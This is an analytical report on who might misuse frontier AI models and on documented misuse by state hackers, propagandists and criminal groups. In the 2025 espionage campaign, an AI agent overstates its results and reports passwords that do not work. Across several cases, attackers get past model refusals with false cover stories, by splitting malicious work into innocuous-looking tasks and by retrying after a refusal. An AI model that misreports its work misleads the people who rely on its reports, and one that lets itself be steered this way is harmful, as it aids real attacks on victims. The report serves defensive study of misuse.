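|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Expert or pioneer | Basic or intermediate | Basic | Advanced |
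| Domain knowledge | Skilled or authoritative | Aware or educated | Educated | Aware |
| Organisation | Institutional | Group to institutional | Siloed | Group |
| Infrastructure | Extensive | General to dedicated | Privileged | Dedicated |
| Money | Substantial | Usually low, rarely high | Minimal | Moderate |
| Time | Enduring | Sustained or enduring | Sustained | Expedient |
| What it lacks most | Enough experts for all its targets | Hands-on expertise | Other people | Knowledge of the target |

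A state intelligence service wants secrets, military advantage or the ability to sabotage a rival. It can absorb many failures but tries not to get caught. In *AI Integrity*, a study of who might secretly tamper with AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) expect the threat of diplomatic consequences and retaliation to restrain states. Criminal law has less effect, since the officers responsible seldom leave their own country. Even a rich service has to choose its targets, because its experts are busy and it has a limited stock of unknown software flaws, which it may not want to use on minor targets.

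Terrorist organisations pursue political aims, territory or their own survival. Individual members may be willing to die, but the leaders usually want the organisation to continue, and Banerjee and Aarne note that military retaliation could end a foreign group's operations. Members of a domestic group face prosecution. These threats are less likely to deter a group that hopes to end the world.

Someone acting alone may have a political cause or a personal grievance, and may not expect to survive or escape. Punishment then deters very little, though the attacker still has reason to fear discovery beforehand. Having no accomplices makes discovery less likely, but it also means that nobody else can supply a missing skill or notice a mistake. Lone attackers vary enormously in skill and resources. The woman who stabbed the British MP Stephen Timms in 2010 spent at most about $75. The anthrax letters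 posted in the United States in 2001 killed five people and infected 17 others. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), investigators concluded that the perpetrator had expert knowledge and highly sophisticated laboratory equipment.

Criminal groups want money, and they avoid attacks that cost more than they bring in. Banerjee and Aarne leave them off their list of likely attackers because secretly tampering with a model would earn them less than ransomware or data theft. For the same reason, few gangs would have much use for a pathogen. Gangs accept the risk of arrest if the profit is high enough, particularly when they operate from a country that won't extradite them, so if one target becomes harder to attack, they may move to an easier one. Some are more patient than Zhang's five hackers. RAND assumes a crime syndicate could spend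 several months on an attack, and Zhang puts the Conti group's ransomware campaigns in the $1–10 million tier.

These categories overlap in practice. For example, an intelligence service can recruit a company employee, an individual with almost no money but with access that an outside gang might never get.

### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more money and staff than most terrorist groups, but its biological weapons still failed. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011) reconstructs the cult's weapons programmes from interviews and correspondence with former leaders. Bleek contributed to the early stages of that research and draws on it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

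By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan. Zhang estimates that its sarin programme cost about $69 million in 2026 dollars. The cult would be in the top tier for organisation, money and time.

In 1990 the cult produced a liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin, one of the most potent poisons known. It may have made as much as 450 tonnes. Members sprayed the liquid near the Japanese parliament, an airport and two American naval bases, and nobody appears to have fallen ill. In 1993 they made 10 to 20 tonnes of anthrax material from a strain used in vaccines. It may have killed some birds and pets, but there is no evidence that it harmed a person.

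The head of the biological programme had done doctoral research in virology, but he wasn't a microbiologist. Bleek argues that he lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The cult most likely never obtained a dangerous strain of either bacterium. Even with one, Bleek expects the cult would have struggled to grow it, avoid infecting its own members and spread it effectively. Help with only one of those stages would probably not have been enough.

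Sarin, a nerve agent, suited the cult's abilities better. Richard Danzig, who led the research into the cult, said that trained chemists can follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult killed seven people with sarin in Matsumoto in June 1994. Its attack on the Tokyo subway the following March killed 13 and injured more than 5,500 (Zanders, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, 2016), though other counts are 12 dead and just under 3,800 injured.

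This was still much less than the cult had planned. It had designed a factory to make thousands of kilograms of sarin a year, but shut it after an accident in the summer of 1994. It then tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical-weapons engineers to help restart the factory.

A model might have helped with that failure. A secretive group can't easily advertise for specialists or ask outsiders why an experiment went wrong, but it could ask a model running on its own computers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) cites a warning from the think tank CNAS that AI help with failed experiments could let non-state groups acquire biological agents faster. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a group like Aum could do far more damage with AI.

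Better advice would not have solved all of Aum's problems, though. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) attribute the failures of its chemical and nuclear projects to fantastical thinking, ideological constraints and capricious leaders. The biological programme had similar trouble. The cult sprayed its supposed botulinum toxin even though the mice it had tested it on showed no ill effects. A group that ignores such a result might also ignore a chatbot's advice.

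Aum also shows that fear of discovery can influence a group that punishment does not deter. When police arrested three of its leaders for land fraud in 1990, the cult assumed a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons facilities. It started again in 1992. In 1993, neighbours complained about a foul smell during an anthrax release and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

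### Who gains most from a model?

Many warnings about misuse focus on unskilled attackers. *Dark Speculation* (2025) describes an argument by Holden Karnofsky, who writes on AI risk, that hardly anyone both knows how to make a biological weapon and wants to use one. If AI gave the skills to people who already wanted to use such a weapon, the number of capable attackers could rise sharply even if nobody else became violent. Righetti's estimate of an elevenfold increase in the number of people able to make a virus relies on the same idea.

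The argument assumes that an unskilled person can use expert advice. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. A novice who gets one wrong instruction among twenty may not know which one is wrong. Experts mainly gain speed, breadth and help with problems, according to the review.

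*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) treats who benefits from a model as dependent on what the model can do. It distinguishes novices with basic equipment at home, teams of tens of researchers and teams of hundreds. The experts it relies on expect one capability to help highly skilled individuals and both sizes of team, and another to help novices, highly skilled individuals and the smaller teams. If they are right, highly skilled individuals and the smaller teams would benefit from both capabilities, which fits the view that people in the middle gain most. These are hypotheses rather than measurements.

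States may gain a great deal from AI even if it gives them no new abilities. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011. If the number of experts limits how many operations an agency can run, a model that does their routine work could allow it to run more. An experiment that tests whether people can do something they couldn't do before would not measure this gain.

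Much of the dispute over who gains most from AI comes from measuring different things. Unskilled people may get the largest relative increase in their chance of success, trained groups that lack one skill may get the largest increase in percentage points, and states may get the largest increase in the number of attacks. The answer also depends on the kind of harm. In biology, AI probably adds more to the risk from small groups with some training than to the risk from states, because states already have scientists who could make a pathogen, and a contagious one could spread to their own people. In espionage, AI is more likely to add most to the risk from states.

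### Do terrorists want complicated weapons?

Some terrorism researchers object that most groups choose simple, reliable weapons. Zhang cites a study of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in today's money. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 and killed almost 3,000 people with hijacked airliners. After his biological weapons failed, Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

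If the objection is right, making a difficult weapon somewhat easier to make will change few groups' plans. Aum strongly influenced American counterterrorism policy in the late 1990s, and specialists still debate whether this led the United States to underestimate conventional attacks.

The counterargument is that AI makes difficult attacks easier. Groups in past plots chose their weapons when producing a pathogen required years of training, and they might choose differently if it required a laptop and a small laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne expect a similar change in cyberattacks, where AI could let many moderately skilled attackers do what once took a state's resources.

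This reply is more convincing for cyberattacks than for biology. A hacker can try code, see at once whether it works and ask the model to fix it. Someone following a model's laboratory advice may need weeks to find out that it was wrong, and may still not know why. A weapon can become much cheaper but still be unreliable, and a group that wants a dependable result will keep using guns and explosives.

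The preference for simple weapons is also only a tendency. Aum kept returning to biological weapons for several years despite repeated failures. Even if only one group in a hundred behaved like that, the risk would be serious, because a biological attack could cause an epidemic.

### The attackers in developers' policies

Developers' safety policies rarely make clear which of these attackers they are meant to stop. Zhang's survey of twelve companies shows that they describe attackers differently. Anthropic gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of a "basic" technical background, while Microsoft lists education in the same subjects as an example of what makes an actor "medium-skilled". OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, refers to a person with only introductory biology experience.

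In their policies, several companies plan for different attackers in different fields. Google DeepMind mentions actors with low to medium resources when discussing CBRN weapons, and well-resourced states when discussing cyberattacks. Anthropic describes several kinds of attacker who might seek CBRN weapons, from individuals to teams backed by experts, but none who might carry out a cyberattack. Cohere, Nvidia and South Korea's Naver describe no attackers in either field.

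Without such a description, a safety test's results are hard to interpret. Zhang suggests that a test for the radicalised researcher should recruit people with doctorates and examine how well a model helps them plan. Testers who recruited second-year students and asked factual questions would learn little about the researcher from a reassuring result. A test for the criminal gang should run over several sessions and measure how much faster the gang could research its target.

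Attackers also differ in how many attempts they can afford. Suppose a model finds a way into a computer system in one try out of twenty, and each try is independent. An attacker who can afford five tries has a 23% chance of at least one success, while one who can afford a hundred has a 99% chance. A tester who stopped after five might call the model unreliable, although a well-funded gang would find it very useful. Zhang cites research by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more cyber tasks when they had larger computing budgets, so earlier tests with small budgets had underestimated what a rich attacker could do.

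Developers that describe the attacker precisely must still decide how much help from their models would be too much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored the policies of twelve developers against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and all twelve got less than 25% for defining the level of risk they would accept.

The companies that publish the most detail about who they expect to misuse their models mostly keep those models closed, so they can still add safeguards if they have misjudged an attacker. DeepSeek and MiniMax, two Chinese companies that release their models' weights, have published little on the subject.

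## What have foreign states done with frontier models so far?

Most public knowledge of how states misuse frontier models comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google employ investigators who look for customers breaking the rules, close their accounts and occasionally publish some of the cases. Security firms and journalists sometimes add evidence from victims' computers or social media.

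An AI company can see things other investigators can't, such as what an attacker asked for, what the model produced and how the attacker reacted to a refusal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, adds that an AI company may catch people still planning a propaganda campaign, whereas a social network usually notices it once the posts are circulating. But the AI company can't see what happens to the material after it leaves the service, and has to learn that from others.

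### What the companies miss

The reports leave out everyone the companies failed to catch, as well as attackers who run a model on their own machines, which a state can easily afford to do. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) notes that China's strategy for online "cyber special operations" emphasises running Chinese open-weight models locally.

Even when a company catches someone misusing its model, it may see only part of the operation. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), attackers may use different models at different stages. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a Chinese group that pooled accounts with Google, Anthropic and OpenAI behind a single relay. Relays like this can hide individual users' patterns from the companies' monitoring.

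The published cases are also not a random sample, so nobody can work out from them how common misuse is. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and it picks the most notable and novel cases to describe in detail.

The companies also have their own interests. Woodward and Rogoyski argue in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that AI developers, which need enormous sums from investors, mix product launches with alarming announcements about how dangerous their models are. Some cases also concern the companies' rivals or plans. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic accuses seven Chinese labs of copying its models, and one of the campaigns in OpenAI's June report opposed building data centres, which OpenAI needs.

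The National (2026) quoted a complaint on X that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified". The complaint is partly fair, because outsiders can't see the conversations with the model. But Anthropic now publishes internet addresses, domain names and other traces for many cases, which outsiders can check against their own records. Anthropic's report also contradicts itself in places. Its overview of influence campaigns lists ghost-written testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session". The testimony was part of an operation that Anthropic links to officials of the United Arab Emirates, and the report's account of that operation says the company could not confirm that the testimony reached its audience.

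Identifying who was behind an account is even harder. Investigators look at language, targets, network connections and anything users reveal about their jobs. OpenAI noticed that one group wrote in Simplified Chinese and used the vocabulary of China's public security system, but could not tell which institution the group belonged to. Many "state-linked" users may be contractors or people hoping to become contractors.

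### The campaign of September 2025

Anthropic detected the best-known case in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), describes an attack on roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

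The group built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. One instance of the model broke the attack into small technical tasks and handed them to other instances. The operators misled the model about who they were and what the work was for, and each task looked legitimate on its own. People and the agent divided the work as follows.

| Stage | The agent's part | The operators' part |
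|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Selected the organisations |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped several targets' networks at once | Almost none |
| Breaking in | Looked for flaws, wrote and tested attack code | Approved the move from looking to attacking |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and certificates and tried them on other systems | Reviewed them and authorised access to sensitive systems |
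| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented each step | Apparently passed continuing access to other teams |

Anthropic estimated from the speed and volume of requests that the agent did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agent spent one to four hours finding a flaw and breaking in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Stealing a database took two to six hours of the agent's time and five to twenty minutes of a person's. At its busiest, the system carried out several operations a second.

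Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins. The agent often overstated its results. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything. Anthropic took ten days to map the campaign. It closed accounts as it found them and informed the authorities and affected organisations.

The company called this the first documented cyberattack carried out at scale largely without human intervention. It did not name the victims, explain how it had identified the attackers or publish technical traces. Woodward and Rogoyski report that independent analysts found the tools unsophisticated and mostly open source, and considered the attack new in how the attackers coordinated the tools and in the volume of activity. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves think AI makes it easier to exploit existing weaknesses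 at scale but doesn't yet get attackers into well-kept systems.

The 80–90% figure measures how much of the labour the agent did. It doesn't measure how much the agent improved the chance of getting in. An ordinary network scanner also does nearly all the work of a scan once someone has started it. The important difference is that the agent used what it had found to decide what to do next, which had previously required a trained person.

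### China

Chinese cases are the most numerous in the 2026 reports. Anthropic traced one group of hackers to Changsha, in Hunan province. Two of them were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company. The group targeted about fifty organisations. It took student data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in South-East Asia. Its AI agents also searched for unknown software flaws around the clock. One search of network equipment found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

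Anthropic calls this espionage but doesn't identify an agency behind it. When the operators broke into systems by hand, their victims were all in China, which is odd for a foreign intelligence operation. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a suspected Chinese group using automated hacking agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform, but doesn't report that the group got into either.

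Much of the Chinese activity on Claude was surveillance. One operator, who spoke no Arabic, tried to recruit informants in Syria with access to Uyghur units of the new Syrian army. The operator used Claude to sort messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and pick out people with money troubles or relatives in Xinjiang. Claude drafted messages to them in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security. It does not indicate that anyone agreed to inform.

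Another operator compiled dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan Buddhists, Taiwanese Presbyterians and followers of Falun Gong, looking for leverage over them. Anthropic believes that a unit that once had many teams of analysts now does this work from a single office and produces thousands of investigations a month. In a third case, Claude refused to write a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but the user tried again and got one that named ten private citizens for the police to control.

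China's influence campaigns have achieved less. OpenAI's June report describes two. In one, people posed as Americans and blamed AI data centres for rising electricity bills. They probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients include provincial governments. The other campaign attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Neither attracted much genuine attention. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest of the Breakout Scale's six categories, which is for influence campaigns confined to a single community on one platform. In an earlier case, ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported.

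### Russia

Anthropic linked the most damaging state espionage in its 2026 report to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments connect to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The hackers targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and were particularly interested in military drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system. They also took over WhatsApp accounts, targeting at least two former senior Ukrainian officials, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa.

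Among other methods, they compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, redirected guests' traffic and offered them malicious downloads. Microsoft's threat intelligence team had described the same method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, so the case is more credible than if it rested on one company's records.

The hackers chose each target themselves but used Claude at every stage, from registering web addresses for phishing (sending deceptive messages to get passwords or access) to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen files. AI agents also checked whether security products had begun to recognise the group's malicious software. If so, the agents altered and retested it until the products no longer detected it.

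Google found a simpler use of AI in malware that Russian-linked hackers aimed at Ukrainian organisations. The hackers had apparently asked a model for large amounts of pointless code to disguise the harmful part. For example, one program checked the computer's daylight saving setting 32 times.

Russia's influence work reached real audiences when a broadcaster carried it. A Russian speaker in the Central African Republic used Claude to write scripts for a radio station founded by the Wagner mercenary group, as well as employment contracts that required loyalty to Russia. The user also had Claude score the staff's articles and recommend whom to dismiss. The station broadcast the material daily, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Four. All Eyes on Wagner, a group of outside investigators, had supplied the tip and independently confirmed who was involved.

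Staff and contractors of Russian state media similarly used Claude as a sub-editor. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova used it to spread false claims about President Maia Sandu before the parliamentary election of September 2025. Anthropic matched some of these accounts' output to published items, ranging from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to text that went out on air, but couldn't tell how much of the outlets' work involved Claude. OpenAI has also banned accounts connected to Rybar, a Russian network that it describes in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) as running a content farm.

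### Iran

Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so Iranian users got in with foreign phone numbers and connections that hid their location. Three accounts belonged to people working in or for state propaganda bodies. They used Claude to write campaign manuals, invent online characters and rewrite official bulletins as posts that seemed to come from independent writers. During the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, they attributed false claims to Western research institutes, including RAND. Channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards published some of the material. Anthropic rated the campaign Category Three.

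Much of the Iranian hacking and surveillance targeted Iranians. Two units linked to the security forces built tools for a shared case-management system, and one claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. The other produced a browser extension that was disguised as a guide to prayer times and collected users' identities from social networks. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people but helped with many requests for software.

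Claude responded similarly to an Iranian hacker working through 16 free accounts. It refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the hacker divided the work into small pieces. The work produced tools for recording keystrokes and stealing mailboxes. Anthropic saw the hacker building and testing these tools, but not using them in live attacks.

Another Iranian user compiled handbooks for targeting American warships in the region. The user drew only on public sources, including satellite imagery services, ships' transponder identifiers and the names of personnel in captions to military photographs. Anthropic reports no attack that relied on the handbooks.

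### North Korea

Reporting on North Korea is much less detailed. Google saw APT45, a North Korean hacking group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws and check that attacks on them worked. Google judged that such a large collection of attacks would have been impractical to manage without AI. Another group, UNC2970, used Google's Gemini model to research its targets, according to Security Affairs' *Google: state-backed hackers exploit Gemini AI for cyber recon and attacks*.

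North Korea also earns money by placing its citizens in remote technology jobs under false identities. American officials say the wages help pay for its weapons programmes. In August 2025 Anthropic described workers who seemed unable to write code or professional English without Claude, and who used it to pass technical interviews and then do the work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) included deceptive employment schemes among its ten cases. These frauds succeed whenever an employer pays the wages, so they may have achieved more than most of the influence campaigns, but Anthropic and OpenAI can't say how many of the workers would have found jobs without AI.

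Anthropic's September 2026 report contains no North Korean case, but the workers may simply have moved to other models or become better at hiding.

### Research with military uses

Anthropic also found people using Claude for weapons research. One, apparently a Chinese defence researcher, built software for planning how to jam and suppress an enemy's air defences, and changed the default scenario to twelve targets in Taiwan. The researcher also had a model running on an internal network, so closing the Claude account may not have stopped the project.

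The biological cases are more ambiguous. A review of 30 days of activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Some, such as work on how bird flu adapts to mammals, could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic did not name the countries or claim that any of the scientists intended harm. Its filters had limited the bird flu researcher to older models, which Anthropic thinks gave mostly clerical help.

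### New abilities or cheaper labour?

The hacking operations in Anthropic's 2026 report used stolen passwords, phishing and unpatched equipment, much as they would have done without AI, and none depended on a technique that defenders had never seen. Intelligence services could already do all of this, but AI gave them more labour. Models now do the reconnaissance, tool-building and sorting of stolen data that, according to Anthropic, used to set well-resourced operations apart.

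Some individual operators, though, gained abilities they had lacked. China has plenty of Arabic speakers, but the operator recruiting in Syria was not one of them. Chinese security agencies can now give such work to a contractor who lacks the usual skills. The North Korean job applicants are probably the clearest example of operators gaining new abilities, if Anthropic was right that they couldn't have done the work themselves.

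Poorer states may gain more than the four main adversaries. In Mali, one consultant used Claude to build the country's intelligence service an interception system covering about 25 million SIM cards on all three mobile networks. Mali could perhaps have bought something similar from a surveillance company, so even here Claude may only have saved money and time.

Speed can also help attackers avoid detection. Security companies slow hackers down by learning to recognise their software, which the hackers then have to rewrite. If agents can rewrite it faster than defenders can recognise it, as the Russian group was attempting, that defence becomes much less effective. Anthropic says this is possible "at least in theory" and gives no figures for how often the rewritten software escaped detection.

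Nobody has measured any of these gains. Anthropic's claim that a campaign would once have needed a team of skilled operators is an informed guess, because there is no similar group of spies working without the model to compare it with.

### How 2026 differs from 2025

In October 2025, OpenAI thought most attackers were adding AI to old methods to work faster, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. A month later, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) described hackers using malware that used AI to change its own behaviour while running. The Chinese campaign of September 2025 still looked exceptional.

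By the following September, Anthropic was finding the same way of working among every type of attacker it investigated. Some tasks no longer involved a person. The Changsha group had thirteen agents collecting public material, including American military documents, on a schedule, and the Russian hackers had automated the renewal of stolen access to victims' accounts. AI had also become part of routine office work, and one Chinese state security bureau had written a manual for its staff on how to use it.

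Influence campaigns changed much less. AI made it easier to write posts and create fake authors, but writing had never been the main obstacle to finding an audience. In May 2026, Google still saw no breakthrough in what these campaigns could do with AI.

Some of the apparent growth comes from the companies looking in more places. Anthropic's report, for example, had a section on conventional weapons for the first time. Apart from one attempt to copy a model, none of the cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Anthropic partly credits its safeguards, but Mythos has never been open to the general public, and the report would not include a state that had used either model undetected.

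## What have criminal groups done with frontier models?

Criminals who work for money have good reasons to try AI early. A fraudster who changes the wording of a message can see within hours whether more people reply, and a failed message costs almost nothing. Suppose a gang sends 100,000 messages and takes $2,000 from one recipient in 10,000, for a total of $20,000. If a model helps it persuade one in 5,000, the total rises to $40,000, even though 99.98% of the messages still fail.

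But adopting a tool is easier than inventing one. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) compares cybercriminals to technology start-ups that have no outside investors and are pursued by the police. Such businesses rarely invent techniques and instead adapt products that already work. Much of their labour is dull administration, which ordinary companies also buy AI to do.

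### From finding victims to hiding identities

Many of the best-documented cases come from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), which has the usual limits of a company reporting on its own customers. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) adds what police across the EU have seen.

Some criminals use models to choose their victims. A member of a Russian-language hacking forum used Claude to analyse files that malware had stolen from infected computers. Claude sorted the websites each person visited and ranked them by frequency, giving the hacker a profile of that person's habits. Fraudulent call centres must contact many people who will never pay, and Europol reports that they increasingly use voice bots to make the first approach and pass likely victims to human operators.

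Criminal groups also use models to persuade victims. One bot on the messaging service Telegram, built for romance scammers, had more than 10,000 users a month. It offered several models and advertised Claude as the one with high emotional intelligence. The bot's messages were mostly in Chinese, but it could write to victims in the United States, Japan and Korea without the clumsy phrasing that often reveals a scam.

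Criminals who break into computers mostly want frontier models to write software for them. A seller in Britain used Claude to build ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and offered it on criminal forums for $400 to $1,200. Anthropic thought the seller could not have written the encryption without help. It reported the advertisements and prices but no attack that used the ransomware. A Russian-speaking developer of another piece of malware knew Windows well but left most of the programming to Claude. Copies of that malware turned up on VirusTotal, a site where people check suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code, so someone may already have been using it.

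Finally, criminals need stolen or invented identities to open accounts and collect money. A Spanish-speaking operator used the programming agent Claude Code to run an invitation-only shop that tested and resold stolen credit cards. Another operator sold synthetic identities. But this trade also needs things a model can't supply, such as SIM cards. Europol describes a Latvian network that rented out phone numbers from 40,000 SIM cards, which its customers used to create more than 49 million online accounts.

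### One operator and 17 organisations

In the most detailed criminal case in Anthropic's report, one operator used Claude Code to run an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations in about a month. The targets included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions.

The operator first wrote a file of standing instructions for the agent. It contained a cover story about testing clients' security under contract, a list of preferred methods, and rules for ranking targets. The agent then worked on every stage of the campaign.

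1. It scanned thousands of the gateways that employees use to reach their company's network from outside, and sorted the vulnerable ones by country and technology.
2. During the break-ins it picked out the most important machines and collected passwords.
3. It disguised malicious programs as ordinary Microsoft software, and tried other disguises when the early ones failed.
4. It extracted and sorted the stolen records, which included Social Security numbers, bank details, patients' information and documents covered by arms-export rules.
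5. It studied each victim's finances, worked out how much to demand and wrote the ransom note.

The operator threatened to publish victims' files rather than lock them. Europol says many victims are now more willing to pay to prevent a leak than to recover data, because companies have become better at coping with lost files. The operator's demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. The ransom notes quoted the victim's financial figures and mentioned regulations it might have broken. The agent also drew up "profit plans" that compared blackmailing the organisation with selling the data or blackmailing the people named in it.

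Anthropic closed the accounts, began building a filter for this kind of activity and shared technical traces with other organisations. It didn't report whether anyone paid.

The company concluded that a single operator could now have the impact of a whole criminal team. The number of victims supports that, since RAND describes a leading crime syndicate as ten experienced professionals working for months. But the instruction file suggests that the operator already had experience in this kind of crime, so the model probably saved labour more than it added skill. The operator's coding agent did work similar to a service that DragonForce, a ransomware group, announced in August 2025, which analyses stolen data and prepares call scripts and letters for extortionists. Europol says the fee for that service can reach 20% of the ransom or more. At 20%, the fee on a $500,000 ransom would be $100,000.

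### What the official figures count

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) tracked complaints related to AI, which it hadn't done in the previous two years. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million. People aged 60 or over lost $352 million of that. IC3 received 1,008,597 complaints of all kinds, with losses of $20.877 billion, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). AI-related complaints therefore accounted for 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of losses.

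The table sets the AI-related losses against the totals that IC3 published for the same crimes.

| Crime | All reported losses, 2025 | AI-related losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise (tricking a company into sending money) | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Fake technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
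| Romance and similar confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3% |

The shares for individual crimes may be slightly too low because the FBI's breakdown by crime adds up to about 13,500 complaints and $799 million, well short of its totals.

A bigger problem is that a complaint counts as AI-related if it mentions artificial intelligence. The count could include someone who lost money in a bogus fund that advertised AI trading, even if the swindlers never used a model, but it would miss someone who exchanged messages with a chatbot for months without noticing. The FBI believes that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved. The rule also doesn't distinguish between a frontier model and a cheap voice-cloning program.

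So the true total could be higher or lower than $893 million. That figure also doesn't measure how much AI added to the losses, because many of the swindlers would have stolen something without it. The figures are least reliable for hacking. Only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and they recorded no losses. A company that receives a ransom note usually can't tell whether an AI agent wrote it, and many companies report no loss to the FBI.

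Europol calls fraud the fastest-growing area of organised crime, but its chapter on online fraud gives no count of AI-assisted cases. *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime*, an article from ASIS, an association of security professionals, puts the EU's losses from all fraud, with or without AI, at $64.1 billion in 2025.

### Modest adoption and much boasting

Researchers who read what criminals write to one another have found much less change. Hughes and colleagues, all affiliated with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, searched more than 100 million forum posts and chat messages. They found 97,895 discussions that began between November 2022 and December 2025 and contained words associated with AI. They read about 3,200 of these closely, and one researcher looked through another 20,000.

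Forum users were excited about "dark AI", chatbots that sellers claimed to have freed from restrictions or trained for crime. They constantly asked for free access, but hardly anyone described using these products successfully. The apparent developers of one much-publicised product eventually admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

Beginners got little from coding assistants, because they couldn't spot the assistants' mistakes and ready-made attack scripts were already easy to find. Experienced programmers saved time, mostly on ordinary tasks they would once have looked up online. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw. Jailbreaks for the main commercial models became harder to find after late 2024 and usually stopped working within days, which pushed people towards weaker models they could run themselves.

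AI made a real difference in businesses that already depended on high volume. Forum members used it to fill websites with text for search engines to find, run social media bots and keep up romance scams. One seller of fake intimate content answered messages in a cloned voice and appeared on a video call with a fake face when a customer was suspicious.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026) reached a similar result on Dread, one of the forums where the British ransomware seller advertised. The paper divides fraud into six stages and finds most of the talk about AI in the stage about tools and capabilities. The stages of carrying out the fraud and extracting the money contained only 8 mentions of AI among more than 1,000 events, and the first came 18 months after ChatGPT's release.

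Adoption sped up in 2026. Hughes and colleagues extended their data to July and found that large numbers of forum members had started using Claude for programming from January, as legitimate companies had. Most of them hadn't become rich from it. Some announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it, and others swindled fellow members with fake Claude subscriptions.

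### How both accounts can be true

This is partly because the researchers and the companies are watching different people. Hughes and colleagues deliberately left out serious organised crime and states. Europol describes closed ransomware groups whose members have worked together for years, write their own malicious software and talk on private channels. One of them, Cl0p, is known for exploiting flaws that nobody else has found. If such a group used AI to look for more such flaws, it would have no reason to say so on a public forum. The hackers in Changsha, whose agents found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month, show that a fairly small group can use this method.

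The evidence is also skewed in opposite directions, because Anthropic publishes its most striking cases, while a forum study describes the typical member, who may never have committed a serious crime. People also have good reason to keep quiet about a profitable method and to boast about a useless chatbot they are selling.

Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI were turning beginners into capable hackers, criminal forums would show signs of it, because criminals who sell tools need to advertise and a proven method would be worth a lot of money. Where AI does help, as with spam, the forums contain plenty of evidence. This argument is convincing for the open market in criminal tools, but less so for groups that carry out their own attacks and have nothing to sell.

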